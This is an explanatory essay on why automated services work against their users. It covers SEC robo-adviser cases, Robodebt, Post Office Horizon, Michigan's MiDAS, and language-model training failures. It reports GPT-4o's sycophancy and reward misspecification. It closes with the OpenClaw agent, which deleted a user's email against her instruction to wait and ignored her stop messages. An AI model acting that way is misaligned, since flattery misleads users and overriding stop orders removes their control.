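# Why automated services act against their users: programming errors, divided interests and the remedies proposed

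## What does it mean for a service to act against its user?

People leave a growing number of decisions to software that others write and run. A program may invest someone's savings or rank the flights a traveller sees. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions, also buy things and delete files for their users. Such a service acts against its user when it leaves that person worse off than the service the company promised would have. A fund that falls along with the whole market has not acted against anyone, because bad luck does not count. The definition does not require malice, or any state of mind in the software.

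The harm has two main causes. Sometimes the software contains an unintended error. In other cases it works as intended, but its makers designed it to give weight to the company's own interests. The user often cannot tell which has happened, because they see only a poor result or nothing at all. The remedy depends on the cause, since better testing finds errors but does little about a company that is content with how its product behaves.

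### Two investment advisers

Two American robo-advisers illustrate the two causes. A robo-adviser uses software to manage clients' investments. The client answers questions about goals and risk, and the program picks a mix of funds and trades to maintain it. Robo-advisers have the same obligations to clients as any other investment adviser. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, stressed this when it announced the first of these cases (SEC, 2023).

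Betterment, a New York company, has offered a feature called tax-loss harvesting since 2014. The software looks for funds that have fallen below the price the client paid and sells them, so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains or income. It then buys a very similar fund to keep the portfolio's balance. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), lists several ways in which clients got less harvesting than they expected. From April 2016, two client databases failed to work together properly, which left harvesting off for at least 150 accounts whose owners had switched it on. A second coding error did the same to more than 600 joint trust accounts. Betterment also halved the frequency of its scans without telling clients, and programmed an undisclosed constraint that limited harvesting for people who held two kinds of portfolio at once.

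| Cause | Period | Accounts or clients that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coding errors | November 2015 to January 2019 | at least 700 | about $1.1 million | about $1,570 |
| Scans every other day | January 2016 to April 2019 | about 25,000 | about $1.9 million | about $76 |
| Undisclosed constraint | September 2017 to January 2019 | at least 3,200 | about $1 million | about $310 |

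The coding errors hurt a few clients badly, but they account for little more than a quarter of the roughly $4 million total. The rest came from software that ran as its engineers had designed it. Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, which goes into a fund for the affected clients. Betterment (2023) said that it expected a median payout of under $100 and that the problems amounted to less than one percent of all the losses it had harvested.

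The Schwab case involved far more money and no reported coding error. Its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee and held between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and what it paid clients. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash. Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns for the same risk. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including about $52 million in returned gains and interest and a $135 million penalty. Clients were receiving their share by January 2023, and ThinkAdvisor's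 *Schwab Sends Settlement Checks to Robo-Advisor Clients* (2023) mentions a couple who got $1,873.

Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so these facts are the SEC's account and no court has tested them. The SEC found violations of the same two sections of the Advisers Act in both cases. One of them, section 206(2), requires only negligence, not intent to deceive, so it could cover both a company that had lost track of its own software and a company that profited from a design it understood. In both cases, much of the legal fault lay in what the firm had told its clients. A class action claimed that Schwab's cash holdings were themselves a breach of duty, but a federal judge in California dismissed it six days before the SEC announced the Schwab settlement (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

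Other robo-advisers had problems too. When SEC staff examined a series of them, "nearly all" received a letter listing deficiencies, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021). Some had no written policies for supervising their automated platforms, which raised the risk of coding errors, and some had not disclosed their ties to supposedly independent third parties. The letters do not prove that any client lost money, but they suggest that many of these firms could not have shown that their software did what they told clients it did.

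### Users, operators and kinds of error

The *user* is the person on whose behalf a service acts, in these cases the client. If that person also owns the system, *owner* is the better word. The *developer* is the company that writes the software or trains the model. The *operator*, which some writers call the deployer, is the company that runs the service for users. Betterment was both developer and operator, since its own engineers wrote the algorithms. A shop that builds a sales assistant on another company's language model is the operator but not the developer.

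*Principal*, a term from the economic theory of delegation, means anyone whose instructions or interests a system should serve. A system can have several. Schwab told its clients that the robo-adviser would seek "optimal return[s]", so a client could fairly conclude that the software had no other principal. According to the SEC, it had a second, because the cash allocation also served the company and its bank.

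A *specification* is the written or implied statement of what a system should do. An *implementation error* occurs when the specification is right but the code or the training fails to carry it out. For example, Betterment intended tax-loss harvesting to run for every client who had switched it on, but it failed to run for about 760 accounts.

A *specification error* is harder to spot, because the system does what its makers specified, but they specified something other than what people wanted. Betterment's constraint on clients with two portfolios comes close. US tax rules disallow a loss if the investor buys a "substantially identical" security within thirty days. A client could hold one portfolio built by Betterment and another designed by an outside manager, with the same funds in both. A purchase in the second could then disallow a loss from a sale in the first, creating a tax cost.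 To avoid this, Betterment's engineers made the software stop harvesting losses in an entire asset class if the two portfolios used the same funds but ranked them differently as replacements. The rule spared clients that tax cost, but at least 3,200 accounts lost harvesting benefits because of it. It is debatable whether the rule was a mistake, since a client who understood the trade-off might have accepted it. Betterment did not tell clients about it until January 2019, and an earlier notice implied that harvesting would continue as before in the Betterment portfolio.

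A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which the operator or developer gains from a choice that is worse for the user. It need not be deliberate. The SEC's 2019 guidance on advisers' duties, as quoted by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, covers conflicts that might sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". Software makes such a conflict last, because someone makes the choice once and the program then applies it to every account. In a risk alert of November 2021, SEC staff warned of harm to clients from a robo-adviser "programmed to act on conflicts of interest". Debugging would not expose the conflict in such a program, which could hold exactly the specified share of cash every day for years without error.

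### Two tests for telling the causes apart

Two questions usually distinguish an error from a conflict of interest: who gains from the behaviour, and would the operator change it once told about it, without a regulator forcing the change?

Nobody gained from Betterment's two coding errors. The company charged no extra fee for tax-loss harvesting and had no evident reason to want it switched off. A client's question exposed one error in June 2018, and an outside adviser's question exposed the other in January 2019. Betterment corrected the code soon after each discovery.

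At Schwab, the affiliated bank gained from the cash held in clients' portfolios. The company's own analyses had already shown the effect on clients, but Schwab kept the cash requirement. Its page on the program, with rates for June 2026, still describes the cash arrangement as a required feature and notes that Schwab Bank earns income on it. NerdWallet's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review 2026* puts the cash at 6% to nearly 22.5% of a portfolio, with the average client between 6% and 10% by Schwab's own figures. Schwab has changed its disclosure and now tells clients that the cash lowers their returns in some conditions, for example when riskier assets do better than cash.

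In its statement on the settlement, Schwab (2022) said that investors may choose to pay no advisory fee and in return let the company hold part of their money in cash. This is a serious defence, because a client who knows and accepts these terms is paying for the service, much as one pays a fee, and it would be strange to say that the service acts against that client. The defence is weaker for the years before 2019, when, according to the SEC, clients did not know the terms.

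The cash has also sometimes helped clients. In 2022, when stocks and bonds both fell, Schwab's robo-adviser had the second-best one-year performance among those that the firm Condor Capital tracked. InvestmentNews' *Controversial cash allocations in Schwab's robo protected clients in 2022* credits the cash for this, along with the way Schwab weighted its funds. A year like that does not remove the conflict, because the bank's income does not depend on whether the cash was good for the client. Suppose a $50,000 portfolio holds 10% in cash, the cash pays 1%, the bank lends at 4% and the other investments return 7%. (The rates are invented.) The client forgoes $300, because the $5,000 in cash earns 6 percentage points less than the other investments. The bank lends that cash at 3 points more than it pays the client, and so takes in $150 before its costs. If the other investments instead lose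 12%, the cash leaves the client $650 better off, and the bank still takes in $150. The company therefore has a reason to hold more cash in either kind of year.

Betterment's reduced scanning is a mixed case. Until January 2016, its software generally checked every account on every trading day. Betterment then split its clients into two groups and scanned their accounts on alternate days, because of what the SEC calls constraints related to overall client trading volume. The software followed the new schedule correctly, so this was not a coding error, and the SEC did not find that it was a scheme to profit from clients. If anyone gained, it was Betterment, which could keep operating without a trading system able to handle daily scans, though the SEC's order does not quantify any saving.

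The second test does not settle the matter. Betterment did return to daily scanning on April 24, 2019, but only after it decided that its trading system could cope. It had not studied at the time what the change would cost clients, so for more than three years nobody had a finding to act on. Meanwhile it kept advertising daily scans, and the email it sent clients after each harvest described the feature as working for them "every day". In July 2018 it added a clause to its contract disclaiming any guarantee about how often harvests would happen, and did not notify existing clients. It seems most natural to read this as an engineering compromise that the company had little reason to examine closely, because other people bore the cost. Automated services may do much of their harm this way, when a company does not want the bad result but does not have to pay for it.

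A programming error can also become a conflict of interest if someone finds it and decides that hiding it suits him better than fixing it, as happened at the investment firm AXA Rosenberg. Barr Rosenberg built the model that the firm used to manage its clients' money, and in June 2009 he learned that the code contained an error. According to the SEC, he told colleagues to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately, and in October he denied to the board that the model had any significant errors. The firm told SEC examiners about the error in March 2010, after learning that an examination was coming, and told clients in April. The SEC put the clients' losses at $217 million.

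The Betterment case is a milder example of this. The company fixed its code promptly but was less thorough about repaying clients. One of the errors had lasted nearly three years, but the company's emails to clients mentioned only missed opportunities in 2018. It wrongly concluded that the error in joint trust accounts had done no harm, so it notified only the client who had asked.

### Wiener's warning

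The worry about specification predates these products. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsalable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what was asked for. If people use a machine that they cannot interrupt in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

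That warning applies only when the machine's purpose is incomplete or wrong and it acts too fast, or too irreversibly, for anyone to step in. Betterment's clients met a slower form of the second condition. They had time to step in, but the harm came from trades that were never made, which few people notice.

Wiener was also answering people who held that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by studying past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of this, could beat the person who had programmed them. Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the best-known of those programs, disagreed in the same journal that September. He wrote that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer or follow from them (quoted in Today in Science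 History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

Samuel's point does not help the owner of the bottle factory, who put the purpose in himself and was ruined by it. Both men also wrote as if the person who sets the purpose and the person who lives with the result were on the same side, and in Wiener's example they are the same man. Schwab's clients, however, had no say in the purpose behind their cash allocation. The company chose that purpose and, according to the SEC, it was exactly the one the company wanted. Wiener's advice to make sure of the purpose is sound, but it does not settle whose purpose it should be.

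Systems that learn from data add a further difficulty, because training can leave them with goals that neither the user nor the company chose. Such a goal begins as an error, but the behaviour it produces can look as if it were meant to serve someone's interests.

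## How do programming errors turn software against its users?

An error can enter a program before anyone writes code. Most software starts from a requirement, which is what an organisation needs. Someone turns that into a specification with exact rules, programmers turn the rules into code, the code runs on data, and staff operate the result. The table follows an imaginary program that checks whether people on unemployment benefit have declared all their wages.

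| Stage | What can go wrong | What normally catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The agency wants to recover overpayments and overlooks how the law tells it to measure income | Lawyers and policy staff review the plan |
| Specification | The rules treat a year's wages as if everyone earned them evenly | Staff who know real cases work through examples by hand |
| Code | The program counts the same payslip twice | Other programmers review the code and test it against the rules |
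| Data | One employer appears under two names, so one job looks like two | Staff compare the records with a second source, such as payslips |
| Operation | Letters go to old addresses, so nobody disputes a wrong result | Complaints, appeals and a gradual rollout bring mistakes to light |

These checks do not replace one another. A tester who compares the code with the specification will pass a program that correctly implements a bad rule. The last chance to catch the remaining errors is while the software is in use, and this works only if people learn of a decision, can dispute it and can reach someone who is prepared to believe them. In the three cases below, an earlier check failed and then this one did too. All three involve public bodies and software that users could not avoid.

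### Robodebt: a wrong rule, correctly applied

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used a system popularly known as Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid welfare. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The system took a person's yearly pay from tax office records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income. If they could not, DHS demanded repayment.

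Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13. Averaging the $26,000 total over the year assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. The person claims benefits only in the second half and truthfully declares no income. The system calculates $1,000 of undeclared pay in each of those 13 fortnights, or $13,000 in all, although the person earned every dollar of it before claiming.

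In an invented example, a benefit of $600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. An averaged income of $1,000 would reduce the benefit by $450, creating a supposed overpayment of $5,850 over 13 fortnights. DHS at first also added a 10% recovery fee automatically when someone did not respond, which would raise the demand to $6,435. The person actually owes nothing, and although the average understates their income for the first half of the year, this does not offset the supposed debt because they were not on benefits then.

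Averaging is harmless for someone with a steady wage, but unemployment benefits go largely to people whose earnings have stopped or are irregular. About three quarters of those affected were on Newstart, a payment for unemployed people, or Youth Allowance, a payment for young people, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Between 20% and 40% of people on these two payments also had some earnings.

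DHS had matched its records against tax data for years before this, but staff investigated a mismatch before it became a debt. The matching found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest, using legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under the new system, DHS expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, nearly 40 times the number staff had investigated each year. The system saved labour partly by making recipients find the pay records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

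These figures come from *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), who investigated after a surge of complaints. Glenn criticised the confusing letters, thin user testing and rushed rollout, but concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". In effect, he had checked the system's results against its own rules, and the rules were at fault. DHS had paused the system in January 2017 but later resumed it.

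Glenn had not heard everything. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had received internal legal advice that averaging might not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of the department's senior officials, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled officers preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The proposal that ministers approved mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Commission classed both officials' conduct as corrupt but did not refer them to prosecutors, because their key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. It cleared four other people. "Specification error" therefore fairly describes the fault in the software, but not the conduct of officials who knew about the problem and hid it.

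The averaging stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In a 2020 settlement, it agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

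Claimants went back to court after a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, uncovered new material. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The payments were due before the end of 2026, and the government planned a law to exempt them from tax, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that financed the lawsuit was still fighting over its own payout in August.

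Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would restore the missing checks. Under these recommendations, budget proposals would state whether they need a change in the law. Agencies would record the basis for their assumptions, consult frontline staff while designing a program, and publish the rules behind automated decisions so that outside experts can examine them. Even a careful programmer working from the Robodebt specification could not have taken these steps.

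### Horizon: a sound rule, badly carried out

Horizon is the accounting system that Britain's Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The Japanese company Fujitsu supplied and maintained it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, regularly compared the cash and stock they held with the total Horizon calculated. If they held less, the Post Office expected them to make up the difference.

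Everyone agreed that Horizon should record each transaction once and add up correctly, but it did not always do so. In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in the software had caused apparent shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. One bug is named after the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, where in 2015 a screen failed to clear after someone entered an £8,000 delivery of cash. Each further press of the key recorded the delivery again, until Horizon showed £32,000 and the branch appeared to be missing £24,000 it had never received.

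Reconciliation is meant to catch this kind of mistake, and it did show that the cash didn't match Horizon's figures. But a shortfall can come from theft, an error at the counter or a bug, and subpostmasters could not see enough of Horizon's records to show which it was. The Post Office generally held them responsible. About 1,000 were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and many others paid for shortfalls out of their own money.

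Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, 10 of them attempted it, and more than 13 others may have killed themselves because of the scandal, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*. Williams was satisfied that Post Office employees, senior and junior, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

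Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024, but compensation has been slower. The Law Gazette gave an estimate of 10,000 eligible claimants in July 2025, with more likely to come. Williams called it "indefensible" that the government would not pay for some of them to consult a lawyer before accepting a fixed offer. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025) summarises his 19 recommendations, which include funding that advice and agreeing on what "full and fair" compensation means. The parties still had no shared definition 26 years after the first branches got Horizon. In July 2026 the inquiry's website still featured only this first volume.

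### MiDAS: accusations without review

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. For almost two years it could issue a fraud finding without an employee looking at the case. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars.

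The state later reviewed more than 20,000 of these computer-only findings and found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor had found almost the same error rate in appeals, where only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the wider review makes it unlikely that this explains the high error rate.

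The computer produced about 28,000 other fraud findings with some staff involvement. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure what the staff contributed. Still, an error rate of almost half is terrible for a process that involved staff. An employee who sees only what the computer has flagged, and works from the same figures, may have little reason to disagree.

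In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter of the year, much as Robodebt averaged them over a full year. Someone who earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits, appears to earn about $460 a week while claiming. Two agencies on different continents made this mistake at about the same time, probably because wage records come in annual or quarterly totals, benefit rules work by the week or fortnight, and dividing the total is the easy way to convert one to the other.

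Appeals should have exposed the pattern early, but the auditor found in April 2016 that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice to the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing findings made by computer alone. Redress has come through reversals, refunds and a $20 million class-action settlement that the state agreed to in October 2022.

### Why some errors last

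When an error costs the operator money, the loss appears in its own accounts, and it has the records and staff to trace the cause. But the operator learns of errors that cost users money through complaints from people who cannot see inside the system, and it can blame those users for the errors until they can prove otherwise.

In his 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, observed that large companies could contest bank errors but ordinary customers could not. Banks sometimes charged the wrong account by mistake. Large companies employed people to check their statements, and when they found a stray charge, they demanded the voucher for it and got a refund if the bank had none. When ordinary customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

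The banks' own figures did not support that confidence. In June 1992 a British minister said that the three million cash-machine transactions made each day produced at most two errors, or one in 1.5 million. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the estimate rose in steps to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the real rate was about one in 10,000. At that rate, roughly one in four people who used a machine every week for 50 years would meet an error.

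Some customers who complained ended up in court. John Munden, a police constable, came home from a holiday to an empty account and disputed six withdrawals worth £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. Evidence at his trial showed that the bank had no quality assurance, changed the live code as often as twice a week, and had not investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions. The man who testified that the system was sound had written it. The court convicted Munden, but he won an appeal in 1996. Subpostmasters were later in much the same position.

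In the United States, by contrast, a New York court held in *Judd v Citibank* in 1980 that the bank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because this put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson compared British and American banks in 1994 and found that the American banks, which carried more of the risk, spent less on security. Most British banks protected customers' PINs with special hardware, while most American banks used ordinary software. He concluded that the British hardware served mainly as a legal defence against customers' complaints.

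The comparison is good evidence of how much it costs banks to believe their customers. British bankers predicted an avalanche of false claims if they paid whenever someone complained. American banks did pay, and false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year.

It is much weaker evidence that liability made banks more careful. A later survey of the field, *Information Security Economics*, states that British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, and suggests that this "may have been" moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. On this account, bank staff grew careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. Anderson did not set out to test that idea. According to *Security Economics*, the economist Hal Varian suggested it to him some years later, when the spending figures still puzzled him.

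Nobody could have measured fraud well in Britain, since the banks kept no central record of complaints. Anderson's evidence came largely from disputed cases in which he was an expert for the customers. Britain and the United States also differed in more than their liability rules. *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) names the Netherlands as another country where banks could pass the cost of fraud to customers and had too little incentive to secure their machines, but that still leaves only a handful of countries and no controlled comparison. The mechanism is plausible, and people who work in the industry recognise it. In *Security Mindset*, a tester calls leadership support, by which he means incentives, the best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects, though he bases this on over 20 years of experience rather than on measurement.

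Two cases don't fit the idea that liability decides which errors get fixed. A later audit in Michigan, reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the unemployment agency had still not programmed its fraud software correctly. This time the software set penalties too low in at least 49.4% of cases, and the agency may have missed $840 million over 20 months. So an error that costs the operator money can also persist, at least in a public agency where no employee or shareholder bears the loss. Betterment's coding errors cost only its clients money, but the company fixed them promptly after questions from outsiders exposed them.

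Liability may therefore have less effect on how quickly a company fixes an error it has acknowledged than on whether it looks for errors and believes the people who report them. A bank has a reason to investigate a disputed withdrawal if it must either refund the money or prove fraud, but not if it can send the customer away.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers at the Post Office

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done through computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, later applied them to machine learning. The barriers also help explain why Horizon's errors did damage for so long, although two of the barriers took an unexpected form in that case.

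When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to assign responsibility to any of them, a barrier known as "many hands". Fujitsu wrote and maintained the software, Post Office managers ran it, investigators and lawyers pursued the subpostmasters, and the government owned the company. After the inquiry's first volume appeared, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, correctly said in its *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm, but this statement does not identify any of them.

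Nissenbaum argues that developers can avoid responsibility for bugs by treating them as an inevitable part of software. The Post Office instead insisted for years that Horizon was reliable, which was worse for subpostmasters than the usual excuse would have been. If the Post Office had accepted that Horizon, like any large system, had bugs, prosecuting anyone without first ruling out a bug would have been difficult.

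Blaming a computer lets the people behind it escape blame. The Post Office instead blamed the subpostmasters, using Horizon's figures as evidence against them, but the effect on its own staff was similar. An investigator did not have to decide that money was missing, because Horizon had already produced the figure, and Fujitsu's programmers were not in the branch when someone had to answer for the shortfall.

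The last barrier, ownership without liability, fits Horizon best. Companies claim the benefits of owning software while refusing responsibility for what it does. The Post Office controlled Horizon and the records that could have cleared people, but the subpostmasters paid the Post Office for the shortfalls. Nobody had written the bugs for profit, but the Post Office had a financial reason not to look for them once it could collect money that had never gone missing.

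## How do errors enter systems that are trained?

Staff at Australia's Department of Human Services could have read the Robodebt specification and found the rule that divided a year's pay by 26. A language model has no such written rules. Training sets its weights, usually billions of numbers, which determine what text it produces. The code that runs the model does the same kind of arithmetic whether the answer is good or bad, so reading it seldom reveals why an answer was bad.

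### Training by reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that already predicts text well and train it further on examples of ideal answers. Then they begin reinforcement learning, which repeats three steps:

1. The model gets a prompt and writes responses to it.
2. Several reward signals score each response, for example on whether it is correct and whether users like it.
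3. The training program combines the scores and adjusts the weights, so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 8 for correctness and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If correctness counts for 80% of the reward and popularity for the rest, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 7.4 to 5.8. If correctness counts for only 40%, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 7.4 to 6.2, and training makes flattery more common. A tester could check every line of the program and find nothing wrong, because it adds up the scores correctly both times. The mistake is in the decision about how much each score should count.

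Errors can also enter when the training examples fit both the rule the developer has in mind and a different rule that gives the same answers on those examples. Bugs in the training code can also cause errors.

### A reward that measures the wrong thing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal a developer or user sets is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. When the proxy is a training reward, the problem is also commonly called "reward misspecification". The report describes an experiment in which feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

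OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a mild early case. Researchers trained a small language model to summarise articles by asking paid labelers which of four summaries was best. They told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A summary made of copied sentences is usually accurate and very quick to check, so the labelers favoured it, and after 60,000 comparisons the model did little but copy. On news articles only 2.5% of its sentences were new, against 96.7% in summaries written by people. The labelers preferred the copied summaries to the human ones, though the researchers did not. Copying did have one merit, since 29 of 30 copied news summaries were accurate.

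The GPT-4o case affected far more people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model, then the default in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had explained more simply that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

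Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

By Sunday, two days after the release, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, for some releases, to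 let volunteers try a model first.

This failure is hard to class as either a specification error or an implementation error. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so by that document the specification was right and the training failed to carry it out. But the reward acts as a second specification, and the training program followed it. A sentence in the Model Spec changes a model only if someone turns it into scores or examples.

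OpenAI withdrew the update within days, without a regulator forcing it to, which suggests an error more than a conflict of interest. The other test, who gains, is less reassuring, because a company can profit for a while from a product that tells people what they want to hear, and OpenAI launched the update because users liked it. The account also comes from the company itself and does not give the weight of any reward signal.

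OpenAI could date that fault to a single update, but another grew over several generations of models. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces much of this habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" style, which unintentionally gave high scores to metaphors about such creatures. That style accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit spread because OpenAI used text from the affected models to train new ones, as Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goblin metaphors are harmless and easy to notice, but a slight tendency to understate risks could spread the same way, and far fewer users would notice it.

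### Examples that fit more than one rule

Training can produce the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to that spot had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, so more practice on those levels could not have taught the agent the difference. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this goal misgeneralisation.

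*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this failure formally. An agent misgeneralises if it does well by the training objective in the situations used for training, but in new situations pursues a different goal while keeping its abilities. Keeping its abilities distinguishes this from incompetence, since the agent in the game could still find its way around. The paper proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may have this result. A proof of this kind cannot show how often that happens in practice.

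Medical software has shown the same pattern. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models relied partly on recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as gaming a measure, but it fits equally well here, because knowing the hospital did help to give the right answer within the training data. The remedy is to change the data, for instance by including hospitals where the shortcut fails, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first.

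### A bug in the training code

The same OpenAI project that produced the copied summaries also suffered an ordinary programming error, with extraordinary results. In another task, the researchers wanted the model to continue a passage of fiction in a positive tone. The training program maximised a score that was roughly

*score = human rating − β × drift*

where *drift* measures how far the model has moved from the natural language it started with, and β sets how heavily that counts. Without the drift penalty, a model can wander into gibberish that happens to score well.

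While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty. The two flips apparently cancelled out for the penalty, which left a score of *−rating − β × drift*. The model therefore kept writing fluent English while training pushed it towards whatever people rated worst. The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else.

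The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run that had gone wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the production line. In this case a programmer could have found the fault by reading the code, and the output was so bad that nobody could have released the model by accident. A bug that distorted the reward slightly would be harder to notice.

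### The deleted inbox

An AI agent also depends on the ordinary software around its model. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was sorting her email with OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. Over the next few minutes she sent messages ranging from "Do not do that" to "STOP OPENCLAW", but they had no effect. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down.

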